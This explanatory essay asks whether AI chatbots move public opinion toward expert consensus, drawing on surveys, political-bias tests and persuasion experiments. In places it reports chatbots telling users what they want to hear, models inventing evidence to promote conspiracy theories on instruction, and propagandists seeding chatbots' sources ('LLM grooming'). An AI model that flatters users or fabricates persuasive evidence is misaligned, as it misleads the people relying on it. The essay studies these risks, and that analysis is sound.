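# Will AI chatbots pull public opinion toward expert consensus?

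## What is the claim, and how many people could it affect?

An AI chatbot lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users, and its rivals include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. People use chatbots to write, to program and to ask questions, including questions about science, politics and the news. Because chatbots answer such questions for many people, they may influence what the public believes.

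The philosopher Dan Williams thinks this influence will favour experts. In "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", an essay published on his blog Conspicuous Cognition on 3 March 2026, he calls LLMs a "technocratising" force, meaning that they shift influence over public opinion toward experts and away from popular or anti-establishment views. He argues that social media had shifted it the other way.

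### Centre, consensus and truth

A chatbot might move its users toward the political centre, expert consensus or the truth, and discussions of this idea tend to confuse the three. The political centre is the middle of the range of opinion in a given country at a given time. Expert consensus is the view most qualified specialists share on a question of fact. The truth is what is actually the case, which specialists can get wrong.

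The centre of public opinion may differ from expert consensus, even on questions that evidence has settled. Large studies found no link between vaccines and autism, and specialists agree that there is none. If half a country believed in the link and half did not, the middle position would be "perhaps", and a chatbot that brought everyone to "perhaps" would leave half of its users worse informed than before. Something like this happened with climate change, according to *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British blog From Arse to Elbow. Traditional media gave airtime to lobbyists and sceptics for the sake of "balance", and this undermined the expert consensus.

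Research alone can't settle how much immigration a country should allow. Economists can estimate the effects on wages, tax revenue and rents, and may agree about some of them, but their estimates don't determine how much a citizen should care about the newcomers' welfare, the pay of the worst-off locals or the pace of cultural change. A chatbot could therefore report all the research correctly and still be unable to say what level of immigration is right. If it nudged users toward a middling level, it would be moving them toward the centre rather than toward what experts know.

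### Williams's argument

Williams's case rests on four premises.

1. Social media gave non-elite views reach. Editors and broadcasters used to decide which opinions found a large audience, and the platforms let people go around them. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, had already argued that the platforms mostly revealed beliefs that many people held anyway, and did less to manipulate them into new ones. Populism, the politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, gained because voters could now find such views and organize around them. Williams also thinks the platforms made debate stupider. As the Ukrainian site Hvylya summarizes him, likes and reposts reward performance, and recommendation algorithms often amplify alarming and divisive messages.

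2. Chatbots' answers lean toward expert opinion. The reason Williams gives is commercial. In the passages quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, he writes that AI companies hope for huge profits from putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and that partisan or false answers would spoil that product. Such answers also carry legal risks and could damage a company's reputation.

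3. Chatbots persuade better than human experts do. A chatbot can bring encyclopaedic knowledge to one person's particular doubt, and can keep answering for as long as that person keeps asking. It also avoids a social problem. Experts who set out to educate the public often seem condescending, whereas a chatbot, in words that Hvylya quotes, delivers the same opinion "without such status threats". Williams points to experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs.

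4. The fair comparison is with the sources people would otherwise use. Williams grants that chatbots flatter their users and adapt to them, and that this biases their answers. He thinks most of the real alternatives are a good deal less reliable.

Brady and Finkel, who have spent years studying what polarizes Americans, would like the hopeful view of chatbots to be true, but in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* they expect AI to deepen polarization. The commercial reasoning is the easiest part of Williams's case to doubt. Incentives could plausibly favor either accuracy or comfort, since a user may want an accurate answer about a tax form and a comforting one about politics. Researchers can measure the answers chatbots give, which are better evidence than the incentives.

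The size of the effect depends on which habits chatbots replace, so it can't be determined by studying chatbots alone. Someone who asks Gemini instead of watching a feed of anti-vaccine videos has moved a long way toward expert opinion, while someone who gets the same answers from Gemini instead of reading the health pages of a good newspaper has hardly moved at all.

Williams claims less than his title might suggest. He calls the thesis "highly speculative", and Hvylya reports that he was convinced mostly by using LLMs extensively himself and comparing their answers with other sources. That is one person's experience, and a philosopher's questions are probably not typical. He also expects the effect to come "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics and communication technologies matter less than deeper political and economic forces. He writes that bringing immigration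 policy closer to what voters want would very likely reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media would. This is a large concession, because it implies that part of the populist vote expresses a policy preference that correct information would not remove.

### Older media, and an objection from history

Williams builds on a distinction that the journalist Dylan Matthews draws in *Pro-social media*. Matthews describes some media as diverging, meaning that they drive people's pictures of reality apart, usually by giving access to more varied views and stories than before. His classic example is the printing press, which let Lutherans spread their ideas on a scale that earlier heretics such as the Lollards never managed. It also let scholars compare texts and notice that they contradicted each other, a point he takes from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein.

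Converging media bring people's pictures of reality closer together. Matthews's example is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. With only three competitors, none gained much by being different, and all of them relied heavily on official sources. Matthews does not idealise the picture of the world that Americans shared, which was slanted. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the activists who challenged segregation on buses in the American South. Convergence means only that people's views move closer together, whether towards the centre, expert consensus or an error.

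Matthews puts LLMs on the converging side because a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until a user supplies a lot of context. He saw this on X, Musk's social network, after an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed a driver named Renee Good. When users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, it answered that she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He calls his theory provisional. His main worry is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a chatbot that endorses each user's delusions would be a diverging medium.

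Williams also draws on Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who argued a century ago that the modern world had grown too large for citizens to know at first hand. Lippmann wanted "intelligence bureaus" to gather facts by scientific methods and explain them to the public and to policymakers. According to Hvylya, Williams says that Western countries partly followed this plan after the Second World War, as they expanded their civil services and science agencies and journalism became a profession. On this account, social media then broke the arrangement, and chatbots are restoring something like it. However, companies build chatbots for profit, whereas Lippmann's bureaus were meant to serve the public. Williams accepts that experts can still be wrong, which was also a problem with Lippmann's plan.

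The post on From Arse to Elbow attacks this style of history. It is aimed at John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, who drew the same contrast between printing and broadcasting alongside his own analysis of chatbots' political answers, but most of the criticism applies to Matthews too. The blogger calls it "crude technological determinism" to suppose that a medium changes whose voices people hear, and argues that the people who already hold power take over each new medium. The early press was an expensive machine that needed a team of craftsmen, and the English state soon controlled it through a monopoly. Cheap printed booklets took another century to become common. Radio, supposedly a medium for elites, had amateur broadcasters from the 1920s. American polarization began to grow in the 1970s, for political reasons, decades before social media.

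Much of this criticism is fair, but it applies to a stronger claim than Williams makes, because he already holds that political forces matter more than media. Printing also mattered to ordinary people who didn't own a press. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports that Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the fourteenth century and 12.5 million between 1454 and 1500, while the cost of producing a book fell by two-thirds in about fifty years. The same article concedes that printing had centralizing as well as dispersing effects, since it spread a London standard of English and made large-scale state record-keeping possible. It therefore bases its argument on how companies make AI today rather than on a general law of media. Only the largest companies and states can afford to run a frontier model, the leading laboratories hire from one small pool of researchers, and their training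 data overlap.

This answers the charge of determinism well, but it doesn't address the blogger's complaint about ownership. If owners shape each new medium to serve their own purposes, chatbots will defer to experts only as long as that suits their owners. The Argument's article itself treats control of AI as an open question.

### How many people ask

The four premises could all be true and the effect still be small if few people consult chatbots about public affairs. Chatbots are widely used in general, and The Argument puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 900 million. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots and about a quarter of all adults did so daily. Roughly four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news.

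Explicitly political use is rarer still. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults, which found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections in the weeks before the November 2026 vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists candidates' positions and fact-checking among the most common purposes. Eight per cent is still about 20 million people, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who ask for help with the decision as well as for facts. Use was similarly low in Scotland. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026), in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, polled Scots in the week before their parliamentary election and found that 71% never used chatbots for anything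 to do with it. But 7% had used one to help decide how to vote, including 13% of people aged 16 to 24.

Use of AI chatbots for news is growing, but unevenly. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on surveys in dozens of countries, puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette notes that the same data show no rise in Britain or the United States. Pew does find an American increase. The Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) reported that 9% got news this way at least sometimes and 75% never did. Haner (2026) writes in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that the share has since "ticked up". AP-NORC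 (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% of American adults in two years. Pew's figure for daily use is more than twice as high, so the trend within each survey series is more reliable than comparisons between them.

One obstacle to wider reach is that chatbot users generally have to decide to ask about politics, whereas, as the Reuters Institute points out, people often come across news on social media by accident. Those who ask tend to follow the news already: 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, against 7% of people who check the news once a day. This matters for Williams's comparison with alternatives, because a keen newspaper reader starts closer to expert opinion than someone who relies on viral videos. It also fits the forecast in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*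 (2026), a political science preprint, that most people will continue to consume little political news however widely AI spreads, and that lasting, large-scale shifts in opinion will be hard to produce.

Search engines are the exception, since they now put AI-written summaries above their links, where users see them without asking. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and 60% told Gottfried and colleagues that they read them. Pew's tracking of browsing in March 2025, cited by The Argument, found that people were half as likely to click on a link when a summary appeared, so people often read the summary instead of the sources. But a summary doesn't respond to the reader's own doubts, and chatbots' ability to do that was much of the reason to expect them to outdo human experts.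 By Williams's own reasoning, then, the form of AI that reaches the most people should persuade them least. Google also disables its summaries for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories.

### Trust and party

Most people do not trust what chatbots tell them about the news. Across the countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 20% do, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else. This gap probably exists partly because experience with chatbots affects trust and partly because people who distrust them have little reason to use them. But some people use chatbots despite doubts about them. In Luxton and colleagues' survey, the youngest adults were among the heaviest users and also the most likely to call AI biased (48%, against 40% of all respondents). Haner reports that 57% of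 Americans who ever get news from chatbots encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes, so many evidently keep using them after noticing errors.

Americans don't trust other sources of information much more than chatbots. Radcliffe and Burton (2026) point out in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* that no source in the AP-NORC poll had the strong trust of more than 27% of Americans, and that public broadcasting ranked highest. But Eddy (2026) found in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* that trust in national and local news rose over the past year in both parties, while trust in social media stayed flat.

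American Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50%, counting independents who lean toward either party). The Reuters Institute finds that using them for news is more common at both ends of the political spectrum, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right, and attributes this to those groups' greater interest in news. If chatbots do draw people toward expert opinion, they are reaching some of the people who start furthest from it.

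Democrats and Republicans differ more in their attitudes to the companies. In Pew's February survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly; two years earlier, the parties had barely differed. Distrust of a company could turn into distrust of its chatbot's answers about subjects such as vaccines. Trust in official information has shifted much faster along party lines. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, after the presidency changed hands, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Partisan trust in chatbots has not reversed like this so far, but trust in federal information did so within two years.

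## Do chatbots' answers follow expert opinion?

Williams's second premise is that chatbots' answers lean toward expert opinion. They do on famous conspiracy theories. The evidence is less clear on policy, because most studies compare chatbots with voters or parties, and an answer can fall between the parties' positions without matching any expert's view.

### What goes into an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism. The underlying model learned by predicting the next word in its training text. That text contains the original scare and a great many articles refuting it, so the model is likely to produce the refutation even before any further training. Learning to predict this text favours views that many people have written down. In medicine those are usually doctors' views, but in other fields they may only be the conventional ones. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026),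 a paper on LLMs' environmental attitudes, describes a concern that models trained mainly on historical data reproduce dominant perspectives and under-represent more transformative ones.

The model's maker then shapes its answers through post-training, which rewards the model for answers that people or other models rate highly. This can train the model to follow medical evidence, but it can also train it to tell users what they want to hear, since people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

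Written rules guide what a company rewards. Anthropic's "constitution" sets out the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude generates training data from it. The company also places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every conversation. OpenAI's rules are part of what *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a chain of command, which also includes instructions from users and from the developers who build products on its models. Such rules describe a target, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's rules a "north star" toward which the company is still bringing its systems.

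If the chatbot then searches the web, the passages it finds become part of the text it answers from. This changes little for the vaccine question, but nearly the whole answer to a question about last night's debate may depend on those passages. The user's wording comes last and can override much of the rest, so someone who asks for the best case against a carbon tax will usually get one.

### A pull toward the middle

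Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times in March 2026, did more than any other analysis to spread Williams's idea. Burn-Murdoch compared the main chatbots' answers about policy and society with those of tens of thousands of Americans in the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. He found that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, pulled toward the centre-left by similar amounts, while Grok pulled toward the centre-right. On average, the chatbots still nudged hardliners away from the extremes when they had information about a user's politics.

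A pull toward one point moves people in different directions depending on where they start. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), a chatbot whose answers sit at −2 is to the left of a moderate at 0 and to the right of a radical at −8. If GPT's answers sit at −2 and Grok's at 2, a left-wing hardliner who uses GPT and a right-wing hardliner who uses Grok will both hear something milder than what they believe. But two moderates at −1 and 1 who choose their chatbots the same way will hear answers further apart than their own opinions. These numbers are invented, but the logic applies to any two chatbots whose answers sit at different points. Convergence therefore depends partly on people not choosing chatbots that match their politics.

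Burn-Murdoch also looked at conspiracy claims, including those about rigged elections and a supposed link between vaccines and autism. The chatbots almost never agreed with these claims, which people who post on social media endorse more often than the general population does.

The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* argues that the scale puts the centre in the wrong place. On Burn-Murdoch's charts, most Americans fall to the left of the midpoint, with a large cluster at the left extreme. After an exchange with him on the social network Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the survey questions emphasise differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If that is right, some of the nudging away from the fringe was away from ordinary Democratic opinion. This is one blogger's account of an online argument, so it is weak evidence on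 its own, but other research shows that the choice of measure matters a great deal.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 41 models with 60,000 respondents to the same election survey. Each model had to pretend to be an American voter and support or oppose policies in one word. All of them fell on the Democratic side, with Grok models the most conservative on average, and they looked less moderate when compared with voters than with legislators and judges. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models leaned left on a standard political questionnaire, but when they voted on 48 Swiss referendums, most agreed best with two parties of the centre and centre-right. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote 97.9% of the time. It may have partly memorised the results, if they were in its training text, and the figure measures agreement with the public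 rather than with experts.

Burn-Murdoch describes the chatbots' positions as both moderate and "expert-aligned". His results on conspiracy theories support the second description, because specialists agree on the answers to those claims, as they don't for most policy preferences. To tell a pull toward expert consensus from a pull toward the centre, a researcher would need many questions on which the two would move opinion in different directions. Rent control might be one, since most economists doubt that it makes cities more affordable and many voters like it.

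### Six models in a Swedish election

People more often ask chatbots to write something than to fill in a questionnaire. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, therefore tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from the online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties, with 77 tasks such as essays, speeches and social media captions. Each request had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Another LLM rated each text from −2 (wholly opposing the proposal) to +2 (wholly supporting it).

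Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, a French model, had similar profiles. ChatGPT's model stood out for its neutrality, writing mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok's positions differed most from the others'. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it averaged 1.2 while the other five averaged about zero, and it leaned the same way on crime and gender. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to match his own views.

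All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The "middle-ground" result also comes partly from how the researchers scored the parties. Every party got plus or minus one or two on each issue, so a perfectly balanced text, which scores zero, is between one and two points from all of them. The models' measured distances run from 1.45 to 1.92. A balanced text will be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party believes.

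The results on gender also suggest that some of the apparent opinions were compliance with the wording of the request. The five models other than Grok scored about 0.8 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and about 0.8 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. The neutral requests included wordings such as an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a helpful writing assistant will argue for whatever the title implies. When the request openly took a side, the models followed it in 83–93% of cases if it favoured the proposal and 97–99% if it opposed it. Grok's answers on gender are harder to explain this way, since it opposed one proposal and supported the other.

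The researchers had not yet finished checking the LLM's ratings against human ones. They also tested isolated requests, without the chat history that builds up with daily use. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that all the models leaned toward the Democrats in a similar American test. Since the same chatbots can look centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States, closeness to the political centre is a poor measure of agreement with experts.

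### A preference for what already exists

Some of chatbots' apparent moderation may be a tendency to favor existing policy. Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave six chatbots two versions of each policy dilemma, one with the policy already in force and one with it as a new idea. In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already policy.

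The team varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% across 24 scenarios and collected 28,800 responses. The chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of this bias.

A human adviser could reasonably favour existing policies somewhat, because repeal has costs. But doubling the rate of support is a large adjustment, and it has little to do with the evidence on birds or emissions. If the pattern carries over to real questions, a chatbot might defend a carbon tax in a country that has one and advise against the same tax in a neighbouring country that doesn't. The Swiss referendums may show a stronger form of this pattern. Grok voted yes on only three of 48 and Mistral on eight, and a no vote generally leaves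 the law as it is. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a related experiment in which LLMs favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did.

### What the companies mean by neutral

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate questions of fact from questions of value, and both allow a model to state well-supported facts without hedging. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) instructs the model to answer factual questions from reliable evidence and emphasize the positions with "the strongest scientific support". On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should normally set out the considerations without taking a side, with exceptions for cases like slavery and genocide. The rules forbid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

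For everything in between, the model should give each view space according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict in the cases that matter for Williams, since a medical myth may be widely accepted without any evidence. The rules also allow a model to explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not try to persuade the user unless asked. If ChatGPT followed these rules perfectly, it would report expert consensus but not promote it unprompted.

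Anthropic says it aims for Claude to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should be reticent on questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The hard part of applying these rules is deciding which kind of question a user has asked. Whether immigration lowers wages, for example, sounds political but is largely empirical.

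AI companies' own tests measure balance, so good scores on them are weak evidence that chatbots' answers follow expert opinion. Anthropic gives its models pairs of prompts from opposing political sides and compares the replies. A model that defended one side at length and gave the other a single sentence would score badly. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

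OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason.

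In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the company's earlier models, and strongly worded liberal prompts led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias, but that share is low partly because most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics. The test also left out web search, which produces some of the worst political answers.

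The political scientist Andrew Hall thinks the pursuit of neutrality has made chatbots too timid. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), he describes asking GPT-5.4 about a congressional race in Florida. The model repeated one candidate's claim to care about affordability without checking his voting record or what economists thought of his proposals. The answer was neutral between the candidates, but expert opinion had no influence on it.

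### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy could stop a chatbot from pulling users toward expert opinion, even if it has accurate information about what experts think. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), Egorov and Sonin model an AI that has more information than the user about a fact relevant to the user's choice. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it slants its advice toward what the user would like to be true.

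Users who know that the AI tends to flatter them can discount the flattery, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's answers vary less with the facts. Users who don't know this mistake the flattery for information. Two of them with opposite politics can ask the same AI about the same fact and then disagree more than they did before.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the distortion from AI flattery matters most when users' beliefs conflict with their wishes, rather than in echo chambers, where the two already agree. For example, a voter may dislike carbon taxes but suspect that they work. A sycophantic AI can give this voter reasons to drop that belief, whereas a voter who already thinks the taxes are useless has no such belief to lose. Better-informed users also get less slanted advice, so the people with the most to gain from expert opinion would get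 the most slanted version of it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from stock-market forecasts to support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it and using flattering language in every task.

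Even so, the conversations brought people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. A version instructed to flatter more brought choices together less, but it still didn't polarize them compared with no chatbot. The most likely explanation is that even a flattering answer contained considerations that people had overlooked.

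This fits Egorov and Sonin's theory better than it first appears, because the AI's objective in their model also includes accuracy, and the net effect depends on the balance between accuracy and flattery. Current models seem to be informative on balance. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other LLMs and found similar average sycophancy and no clear upward trend. Their participants also rated the extra-flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable, which partly supports Williams's view that the market rewards accuracy. However, most of the 30 tasks were economic games and judgements, and people may want more flattery about their politics than about their investments.

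### When the sources are bad

A chatbot that faithfully reports what it finds can still be wrong about politics if it relies on the wrong sources. Hall and Sho Miyazaki tested this during Japan's general election of February 2026. They invented 36,300 voter profiles with views on 12 policy issues and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, which party each voter should support. According to *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a report from APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, all five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for left-leaning profiles, although other parties held much the same positions on these issues and the Communists had about 0.9% of lower-house seats.

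A general left-wing bias doesn't explain this, because three of the five models mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party when the profiles contained no policy views. The researchers attribute the result to the models' sources. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata*, free online, while Japan's big newspapers block AI companies' crawlers to protect their copyright. The party's website was among the models' most cited sources. When Hall and Miyazaki asked the models to sort 30 websites into news and public relations, the models often put the party's site under news. Hall repeated the basic experiment with newer models, including Anthropic's, and got the same pattern.

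Gemini made a different error in Germany. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared its recommendations with those of a simple formula that matched voters to the nearest party on the issues they cared about most. Gemini usually picked the right ideological bloc but often the wrong party within it. It recommended Die Linke, the far-left party, to under 2% of respondents, far fewer than the formula did. In Japan, other chatbots recommended the far left too often. Differences in the text the models draw on could produce both results, which a fixed political slant couldn't easily do.

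The Japanese result raises a problem for Williams that sycophancy doesn't. Expert opinion and careful journalism are expensive to produce, and their owners increasingly restrict access to them, while propaganda is free. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer and began searching the web more. NewsGuard designs some of its prompts to mislead the chatbots, so 35% is not the error rate an ordinary user would encounter.

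That is still far from Burn-Murdoch's "almost never", and the age of the claims probably explains much of the gap. Chatbots are trained on decades of rebuttals of the vaccine myth, but a rumour from last week may have no rebuttals yet, and a chatbot that searches for it will mostly find people spreading it.

Propagandists can exploit this by publishing in bulk so that chatbots absorb their material in training or find it in a search, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year and have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated Kremlin disinformation and 8% cited the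 network, mostly in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that these answers came from gaps in the available information, and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation. If so, newspapers that block AI crawlers may expose chatbots to propaganda as much as propagandists do. Both tests used models that are now more than a year old.

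## Do people who consult chatbots change their minds?

Accurate answers affect public opinion only if people believe them. In experiments people often do, and a few minutes with a chatbot can weaken beliefs that psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. But in most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot which way to move people's opinions. In trials closer to everyday use, chatbots inform people about as well as a search engine does.

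### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as certainty or control, which implies that facts should make little difference. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that believers had rarely seen counterevidence that addressed their own reasons for believing.

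The researchers asked Americans online to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The 2,190 participants who believed their theory then had three rounds of conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's theory and evidence and argued against the theory. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

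In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more. In both, treated participants lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first study, 27% of treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. The effect had not shrunk two months later. Belief fell even among participants who called the theory highly important to their worldview, but only by about 6 points.

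A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly. Although the group was small, this suggests that the model moved people toward the truth rather than simply against conspiracy theories.

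The researchers paid people to take part, gave GPT-4 Turbo each participant's reasons for their belief in advance, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them. The study therefore measures what a chatbot can do when it is told to argue against a false belief. Its results may not apply to a believer who opens ChatGPT and asks for more evidence of a cover-up.

*Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, narrows this gap a little. They tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Belief fell even when the model only offered factual information, and it also fell when participants knew that the AI was meant to change their minds. Only the version in which the model had to persuade without counterevidence did not reduce belief.

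*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a further experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also reduce these beliefs when people think they are talking to a human. This is some evidence against part of Williams's third premise, that chatbots persuade partly because they don't threaten people's status as human experts do. The arguments seem to work whoever appears to be making them. Chatbots would then have an advantage mostly because few experts know the details of every conspiracy theory and have time for each believer.

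The method is weaker when there are few facts to supply. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on urging caution while little was known.

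Those conversations may also have had a lasting benefit. Two months later, participants were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on suspicions about a church shooting that happened soon afterwards.

### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can use the same method to promote a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The sizes of the two effects were not significantly different. A version without safeguards produced similar results,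 so GPT-4o's safeguards made very little difference here. Participants also found the chatbot more collaborative, and its arguments stronger, when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced the rise in belief, to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at 11. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive true details and leaving out their context.

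The researchers then tested four newer models, allowing each to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies can evidently train a capable model to resist such instructions, but in early 2026 most had not done so.

Falsehood did have some disadvantages. When a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, belief dropped below where it had started, although a user whom a chatbot has misled at home is unlikely to have such a conversation. Debunking also produced more very large changes of mind than promotion did, and it had far more effect on what people said they would post on social media.

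Chatbots' persuasiveness therefore helps whatever position they take, whether or not experts share it, so Williams's third premise supports his case only where his second, that chatbots' answers lean toward expert opinion, is true.

### More claims, less accuracy

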